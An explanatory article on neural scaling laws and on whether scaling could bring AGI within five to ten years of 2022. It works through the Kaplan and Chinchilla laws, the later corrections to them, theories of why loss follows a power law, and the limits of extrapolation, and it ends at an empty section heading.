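# Scaling laws and the projection of transformative AI within five to ten years

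## What the projection says and the terms it uses

Scaling laws are measured regularities in how a neural network's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as researchers increase the network's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. By 2022 these curves, together with the abilities of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had persuaded many people that enlarging existing methods might be enough to produce human-level AI soon. In June of that year, machine-learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger reported that many people saw a possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in the next 5-10 years from simply scaling up current approaches dramatically". They allowed for a few tweaks, and probably for added modalities such as images, but most of the training would still consist of fitting a model to a fixed body of data. Counted from June 2022, the projected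 period runs from mid-2027 to mid-2032, so as of December 2026 it has not begun.

The claim is weaker than it may look, because Kirk and Krueger were reporting other people's belief without endorsing it, and that belief was in a possibility with no probability attached. In a survey from the same summer, 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences gave, in aggregate, a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2029, and a 50% chance by 2060 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). So it was ordinary in the field to give AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving inside the window, but not to expect it.

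### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper that made scaling laws widely known, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

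Loss turns those probabilities into a score. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model might be given the text "She put the ice cream in the" and assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the next three words, "freezer and left". If each word is one token, the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is the model's loss, 1.39 nats, or 2 bits with base-2 logarithms. Raising *e* to the power 1.39 gives 4, so the model did about as well as a random guess among four equally likely tokens. If each of the three probabilities were a fifth higher, the loss would be 1.20 nats. A model that gave the same probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of 10.8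 nats. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, which is never fully predictable.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training changes them again and again in whatever direction lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues counted the arithmetic this takes. Running one token through a network of *N* parameters costs about 2*N* operations, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes 6*N* operations per token, and for *D* tokens of training:

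$$C \approx 6ND$$

The result is in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the training data quadruples the compute. For example, the essayist Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) puts GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing this total by 6*N* gives about 300 billion training tokens.

### How the models learn

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a large fixed body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including both fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a person or program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. When Kirk and Krueger wrote, post-training was normally a much smaller job than pretraining, and the projection assumed it would stay that way.

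Pretraining is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the data collected. The rule does not restrict how the model achieves that loss. If a correlation holds throughout the data, relying on it does not increase the loss.

Training is offline when the data set is fixed, and online when the model's own actions produce the data. A chess program learns offline if it studies a million recorded games and online if it plays against itself. The distinction is less clear in practice, because developers retrain models on data that earlier versions have influenced. Kirk and Krueger stressed the offline part of the projection because they suspected that offline training would leave models causally confused, meaning prone to mistake a correlation for a cause.

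### Which threshold?

Kirk and Krueger mentioned transformative AI and AGI together, but the terms mean different things. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that popularised the term "transformative AI", defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places even AI surveillance that could irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments far below that threshold.

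AGI roughly means a system that can match people across nearly all cognitive work, whatever its effects. It could arrive without being transformative at first, since firms might take years to reorganise around it. A narrower system might also transform the economy while still failing at things most adults find easy.

There is no agreed test for AGI either. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as 吴 recounts in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it from 0 to 100% with test batteries adapted from human psychology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems evaluated in 2025 do not meet this second standard, because it requires parity across the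 whole range of abilities and theirs were uneven.

People often talk about AGI without defining it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, "AGI 2027", also has neither, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score it.

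The choice matters for dates. These are forecasts of when various thresholds have a 50% chance of having been crossed:

| Threshold | Forecasters | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 |
| The same | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2022 | 2164 |
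| The same | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| A leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | mid-2028 |
| The same | Eli Lifland, early 2026 | mid-2030 |

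The expert-panel row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last two rows come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the dates, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the threshold. According to the later update, the group now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

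Definitions can't be assumed to explain the whole spread, because different people made the forecasts. The survey rows are better evidence of the effect of definitions, because in 2023 Grace and colleagues drew both answers from one pool of researchers. The dates were still about 70 years apart, although a world in which machines can do every task is very nearly one in which they can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers asked for the year in which there would be a 50% chance of machines mastering every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities at fixed years implied 34 years.

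The 2022 projection of "AGI in 5-10 years" could therefore be true under one definition of AGI and false under another in the same year. The coding threshold is also much lower than AGI, so a date for reaching it doesn't by itself show whether the projection is correct.

### The scaling hypothesis

The idea that scale might suffice is older than GPT-3. Its best-known statement before the scaling laws is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later, and statistical methods had also won out in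 speech recognition. Sutton's explanation was that computation kept getting cheaper, and that search and learning were the two methods that seemed able to use any amount of it.

Sutton gave no date for AGI and said nothing about language models. In the essay, he wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". This goal partly conflicts with pretraining a model on human writing, because the model takes in a great deal of what people have discovered.

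Gwern's essay, written in response to GPT-3, went further and set out the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern argued that predicting text comes to require such behaviour because the easy patterns run out. A model first learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together. After that, its remaining errors increasingly involve meaning. Always choosing the right pronoun for a character named Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference. People achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argued that a model would have to reason about causes and other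 minds to match them.

He had once doubted this because it seemed "too much like a magic trick". The required understanding might have needed more text than exists, or vastly larger models. GPT-3 changed his mind because it was over 100 times the size of its predecessor and its gains had not tailed off. In May 2022, a month before Kirk and Krueger wrote, he recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people had at first scoffed at GPT-3, and he judged that his hypothesis was holding up.

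In the weak version, scale is necessary but may not be sufficient. Gwern attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Researchers would still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and large amounts of compute would help them find those algorithms and then scale them up. He guessed that this would take another decade or two from 2020, which means 2030 to 2040. The early end of that range falls inside the 2027–2032 window, so someone who holds the weak version could accept the projection's dates but not its route, because "a few tweaks" leaves little room for algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

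### The links of the argument

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepted much of the enthusiasts' reasoning but disagreed about speed. He agreed that more compute and data would keep lowering the loss, that this could well continue until only true noise was left, and that a model which had learned every pattern in human text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. But he argued that the scaling curves matter for the near future if ten times the compute makes a model noticeably smarter, whereas if it takes a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, AGI through scaling may be possible in principle and still be irrelevant to anyone's plans. The enthusiasts' evidence about speed was mostly that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and he thought that prompting, the usual way of testing such models, was too unreliable to show it.

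A projection with dates needs somewhat more than these steps. Spelled out, it needs five things to be true:

1. Loss falls predictably with more parameters, data and compute, including beyond the range that anyone has measured.
2. Lower loss brings new or stronger abilities.
3. Companies will be able to supply the chips, electricity, data and money in time.
4. The threshold for AGI lies within reach of that much scaling.
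5. The methods stay much the same, with most of the training still offline.

The fitted curve predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. Gwern extrapolated the curve to a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's compute and found that the loss would fall from about 1.73 to 1.24. He said he did not know what that successor would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

Someone who slightly doubts every link can still accept the possibility that Kirk and Krueger described. Five independent claims, each 80% likely, have about a one-in-three chance of all being true. This figure is only an illustration, because the real links are not independent. For instance, if models become useful early, it is easier to raise money for larger ones.

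The claim that methods stay the same also differs from the other four because, if researchers prove it false by finding much better methods, AGI may well arrive sooner. The forecasters of 2022 could therefore be right about the date but wrong about how AI got there. That mistake would matter little to anyone who only wants to know when to expect AGI, but it would matter a lot to Kirk and Krueger, who were worried about models that learn mostly offline.

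## How a model's loss falls with size, data and compute

The projection starts from a regularity that researchers had measured before the first GPT model existed. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu studied how quickly leading models in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition improve with more training examples. They cut each training set into subsets, typically starting at about a thousandth of the data and doubling from there. For each subset, they searched for the model size that made the fewest errors on held-back examples. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

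In all four areas, the error followed a power law across a wide middle range of data sizes:

$$\text{error} = a\,D^{-b}$$

Here *D* is the amount of data, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers find by fitting the formula to their measurements. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2⁻ᵇ, so the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent *b* sets how steep the line is, and it differed a lot between tasks:

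| Task | Exponent | Fall in error per doubling of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4.4% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6.3% |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 8.5% |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 19% |
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 19% |

Loss fell most slowly for language, where an exponent of 0.066 means that halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data. Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so that each doubling of the data would cut the loss by 29% or 50%. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why their exponents were so much smaller.

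They also found that better network designs moved the line down without making it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. A better design had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount, and each further doubling of the data still cut the error by the same percentage. They expected every line to flatten eventually, at a level of error that no model could avoid, but they had reached that level only on toy problems.

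### Three power laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, turned this into a much fuller account of one case. They trained transformers, the type of network used in the GPT models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate power law for each input:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

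*N*, *D* and *C* are again parameters, training tokens and compute, with *C* in petaflop/s-days. Each formula applies when the other inputs don't limit the loss. The law for parameters, for example, assumes more data than the model can use. It gives a loss of 2.30 nats per token for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one with 3 billion, a drop of about 5%. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%.

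The compute law matters most for forecasting because it describes how loss falls with more compute if developers divide it well between parameters and data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, an 11% fall. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times, but it is a bigger improvement than it sounds. A loss of 2.30 nats is roughly equivalent to guessing at random among ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.15 nats to guessing among about three.

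The result was persuasive because little besides size, data and compute affected the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. When they tested the models on books or Wikipedia, the loss was slightly higher than on the web pages used for training, but the two fell in parallel. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. They said they had no solid theory for any of the formulas, and called the dependence on model size and compute "especially mysterious".

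The paper advised using extra compute mostly to make models larger. For the lowest loss at a given compute budget, *N* should grow as *C*⁰·⁷³ and *D* only as *C*⁰·²⁷, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on just 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this looks inconsistent with the exponents, since doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does. This happens because larger models learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues also modelled the loss partway through training, as the sum of a term for size with an exponent of 0.077 and a term for the number of training steps with an exponent of 0.76. The steps term shrinks so fast that continuing a run soon brings little improvement. To make the best use of compute, developers would stop training while the loss was still about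 10% above its eventual level.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers acted on that view by building larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter

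Two years later, DeepMind researchers concluded that these models were far too large for their budgets. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, and read off which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best *N* grew as *C*⁰·⁵⁰.
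2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses for one budget form a valley, since a small model lacks capacity and a large one sees too little data. The bottom of the valley moved as *C*⁰·⁴⁹.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses, and it gave *C*⁰·⁴⁶.

On all three estimates, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The formula from the third method is the best-known version of the Chinchilla law:

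$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the last is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

The best division of a budget follows from the formula. Compute is about 6*ND*, so for a fixed budget *D* equals *C*/6*N*. Substituting this and looking for the lowest loss gives the condition

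$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and from it *N* ∝ *C*^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly one half. Parameters and data then grow together, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

To test the idea, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the budget that had produced Gopher. It had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The published constants give these predictions:

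| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

The scaling laws predict that, relative to Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.03 nats and its smaller training set raises it by 0.09. As predicted, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, although Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a larger training set is more likely to contain some of the test passages. This is good evidence that the laws extrapolate, because Chinchilla used almost 200 times the compute of the largest budget in the valley experiments. But it is only one comparison, and the team had no other runs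 of that size to check.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb. With *D* = 20*N*, compute is 120*N*², so a developer can find the best model size by dividing the compute budget by 120 and taking the square root. By this rule, the best model for GPT-3's budget would have had about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's actual size, and been trained on a trillion tokens. From then on, data was as much of a constraint as chips, and anyone projecting further gains from scale had to seriously consider whether enough text exists.

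Training on about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Under a corrected version of the formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much compute per token. For a product with many users, the savings from running the smaller model outweigh the extra training cost, so developers now commonly train on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

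### Why the two papers disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 lead to very different models at large budgets, so relying on the wrong one was expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and is usually lowered gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and had taken losses for short runs from partway through long ones, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length.

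Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, instead traced most of the gap to how the teams counted parameters. A language model contains an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these numbers out because the trends looked cleaner without them, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but one of Kaplan's small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters by Kaplan's count and another 6.6 million in its embeddings.

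Kaplan's parameter count left out the embeddings. As a small model grows, this count rises by a much larger factor than the total, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves over Kaplan's range of sizes, counting parameters as Kaplan did. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the formula's true exponent was about one half. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs using both counts. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters included and 0.74 without the embeddings.

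In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's experiments on two data sets and corrected the faults one by one. Kaplan had ignored the computational cost of the network's last layer, used a warm-up period at the start of training that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with Chinchilla's. This explanation overlaps with Pearce and Song's, since leaving out the embeddings also leaves out the last layer's cost. Both studies also give evidence against Hoffmann's own explanation, which was the learning-rate schedule. In Pearce and Song's tests, changing how the learning rate declined moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49.

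The teams' compute laws also have different exponents, but these describe different quantities. In Kaplan's law, loss falls as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁰ (or *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁷ in an earlier fit that did not adjust for batch size), while the Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, depending on the version of the constants. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible term, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, whereas Chinchilla's applies only to the part above *E*. Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to simulated Chinchilla data, using Kaplan's small models and method of counting, and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

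Progress looks faster when only the loss above the floor is counted. Halving that part takes about 50 to 90 times the compute under Chinchilla's law, while halving the entire loss takes a million times the compute under Kaplan's.

### A replication from a chart

The Chinchilla formula also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to replicate the DeepMind paper's third method. They worked from a chart in that paper where each dot's position showed a model's size and compute, and its colour showed the loss. They extracted these values for 245 runs from the image file, then dropped five outliers that had seen very little data for their size. The published formula did not fit the remaining 240.

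The published constants were off for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the program that searched for the best constants averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the paper's margins of error were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

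The corrected formula is

$$L(N,D)=1.817+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, which resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. The faulty constants implied about 70, although the team's other two methods gave about 20 and Chinchilla itself was trained at that ratio. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a gap about half as large as the original constants gave.

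The correction therefore strengthened the case for the advice but weakened confidence in the numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supported the advice. It deliberately distorted the parameter counts used in the analysis and found that the main results held even when the distortions were sizable. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters can vary with the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for cleaner data.

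### Why the curve might be a power law

A formula that only fits past data is less trustworthy beyond the range of that data than one that follows from a known mechanism. Several theories propose mechanisms for scaling laws, and their predictions differ.

One begins with the geometry of the data. Photographs of a single rotating cup contain millions of pixels, but a few numbers, such as the angle and the lighting, determine them all. In mathematical terms the photographs lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network divides such a surface into patches and learns a simple approximation on each. If the surface has *d* dimensions and the number of patches grows with the number of parameters, the width of a patch shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*). A straight-line approximation has an error proportional to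 the square of that width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so

$$L-E\;\propto\;N^{-4/d}$$

The more dimensions the data have, the flatter the curve. This fits Hestness's finding that a better model design does not change the slope, because the dimension is a property of the data. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation on artificial problems in which they could vary the dimension. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) added that the relation applies only when the fineness of the patches limits the model. When a model of fixed size is trained on more and more data, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it can reach shrinks as 1/*D*, whatever the dimension.

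The theory is hard to test for language because nobody has an independent measure of the dimension of text. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, and the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would imply between 11 and 12. Most of that difference comes from whether the fit includes a floor on the loss, so the theory doesn't yet explain much about real language models.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes a rival theory, in which a model's knowledge is a long list of separate skills. Some skills, such as closing a bracket, help predict far more tokens than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first. If the *k*-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+α)), then after a model has learned the first *n* skills, the ones it lacks add an amount proportional to *n*^(−α) to its loss. If each skill also takes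 up a similar number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the parameter count *N*, so this part of the loss falls as a power law in *N* with exponent α.

The theory can be checked against the measured exponents. Suppose that a model must see a skill in use some fixed number of times before learning it. The number of skills it can learn from *D* tokens then grows as *D*^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. With the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.348 for parameters, the exponent for data should be 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37. Kaplan's exponent for data is also higher than predicted, at 0.095 instead of 0.071. So this simple version of the theory is wrong somewhere, perhaps in assuming that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn or the same amount of room in the model.

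It also predicts that individual skills arrive abruptly and that the total loss looks smooth only because there are so many skills. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make much the same claim about tokens in the title of their paper, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They also write that it remains unclear why the total should follow a power law in particular. If this account of skills is roughly right, an ability that matters a great deal to people could arrive with almost no visible change in the loss.

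More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a summary of three papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the curve to three effects:

- A network has to represent many more features than its layers are wide, so the features interfere with one another. This contributes a loss proportional to 1/width.
- Successive layers mostly reduce error by averaging, which contributes a loss proportional to 1/depth.
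- The remaining loss falls with training time to the power −1/3. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* derives this from the way language models turn their outputs into probabilities. As the model grows confident about the next token, the signal that drives learning fades.

If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameter count grows as the cube of its width, so the losses from width and depth both fall as *N*^(−1/3). When training uses each token once and the batch size is fixed, training time is proportional to data, so the part of the loss that depends on training time falls as *D*^(−1/3). The theory therefore predicts an exponent of 0.33 for both parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.348 and 0.366 from the Chinchilla runs, each with a standard error of about 0.02. These predictions are much closer to the measurements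 than the skills theory's, although the comparison uses only one set of runs.

Researchers disagree about whether the slope comes from the data or from the training method. The one-third result is supposed to hold regardless of most details of the data. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues claim almost the opposite. In 2026, as the blog post *scaling laws* describes, they predicted the data exponent from measurable statistics of the text. The answer matters for forecasts. If the slope comes from the text, developers can change it only by changing the text. If it comes from the output layer, they might redesign that layer, as the one-third paper suggests trying, and get more from every later increase in compute. Hestness and colleagues looked for a way to steepen the curve in 2017 and found none.

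### Where extrapolation can fail

The loss falls more slowly as it approaches its floor. Gwern's extrapolation to a thousand times GPT-3's compute had the loss falling by 28%, which matches a power law with an exponent of about 0.048 and no floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss of the best possible model would fall by only 6% over the same range, from 1.99 to 1.87. The two formulas describe different texts and vocabularies, so the losses aren't comparable, but the percentage falls roughly are. Anyone who used the 2020 curve in 2022 to project the models of 2030 was therefore relying on a curve that had to flatten.

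The later model could still be much better, since even a small decrease in total loss might reflect a large gain in ability. In the same calculation, the part of the loss above the floor falls by 71%, from 0.18 to 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues gave a good reason to watch this part instead of the total. Adding random tokens to every passage would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model less able. In a discussion under the post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a commenter pointed to experiments on other kinds of data in which models kept getting better at a follow-on classification task as their loss approached its floor.

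Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. DeepMind's published constants put it at 1.69 and the corrected ones at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. For the model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, that standard error is more than half of the 0.05 of loss that would remain above the floor under the formula. The formula predicts the next model's loss, which is close to those already measured, quite well, but it is much less accurate for the total improvement remaining.

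Kaplan and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their scaling laws must eventually fail. They recommended increasing data so slowly that, as compute grew, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, though the compute and parameter figures could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction. They suggested that models might have extracted everything reliable from text by that point. GPT-3, trained the same year, used more than a third of that compute. But the apparent limit arose mostly because Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little data. If data grow as the square root of compute, as Chinchilla's law implies, the data law gives an exponent of 0.0475 for compute, close to the compute law's 0.050, so the two predictions hardly converge.

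A curve can also bend before it reaches any floor. Kaplan's data have a visible lump where networks go from one layer to two, and the team left the one-layer networks out of its fits. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the relation between compute and the best model size, and thought that even smaller models than they recommended might be best at large budgets. Later in 2022 Ethan Caballero, David Krueger and two colleagues proposed a general formula for such cases in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. Krueger is the same researcher who had reported the projection that summer. With one bend, the formula is

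$$y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

Here *x* is the scale, such as compute, and *y* is the loss or another measure of error, with *a* as its floor. Well below the scale *d*₁ the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent *c*₀, and well above it the exponent is *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f*₁ sets how gradually the exponent changes. Each further bend adds another bracket with three more constants. Unlike a plain power law, the formula can describe error that rises before it falls, and abilities that stay flat for a long time and then improve suddenly.

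But it can't find a sharp bend in advance. With *f*₁ = 0.5 and *c*₁ = 0.1, for example, the bend would triple an exponent of 0.05, a drastic change for language. Yet the loss of a model trained at a hundredth of the scale of the bend would differ from the plain power law by only about five parts in a million. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the random starting point of a run moves the loss by about 0.02 nats, thousands of times more. A long straight line is therefore evidence against bends within the range it covers and just beyond, but only weak evidence about what happens at a thousand times the scale.

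Fitting errors also grow as a scaling law is extrapolated to larger models. For a model of one billion parameters, DeepMind's training-curve method gave a recommendation of 20 billion tokens, and its faulty formula gave 27 billion. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, they gave 216 trillion and 1,426 trillion, a more than sixfold difference caused by a small mistake in an exponent. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that 45 of them fitted power laws and that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. It also showed that choices such as which runs to include and where to start the search for constants can change a paper's conclusions.

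Newer work has found faults in the Chinchilla formula. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes a replacement called Farseer, which fits measured losses better and extrapolates more accurately from small models to large ones. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss into three components and found that only one follows a robust power law. That component makes up most of the loss in small models but a shrinking share in large ones, which they say is why the law breaks down at large scales. Total loss should gradually depart from the old curve, falling more slowly than it predicts, so extrapolations from small models would be too optimistic.

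The standard laws also don't cover all the ways today's models are built and trained. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), another survey of more than 50 studies, reports that models often deviate from the laws if they handle images as well as text, or if they are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The laws do not cover reinforcement learning either. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, finds clear laws only for adding parameters while the mix of data stays fixed and loss is measured on that same mix.

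Within those limits, developers still use the laws daily to plan training runs, a more modest use than predicting AGI. In June 2026 the AI researcher Lilian Weng called them one of the field's most critical empirical findings. Her *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* describes them as essentially about how to divide "precious compute" between parameters and data. By training a series of small models, a developer can work out how to build the next large one and roughly what loss it will have. If the data or the type of network changes, the developer has to train a new series, because the old constants may no longer apply.

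## From lower loss to new abilities

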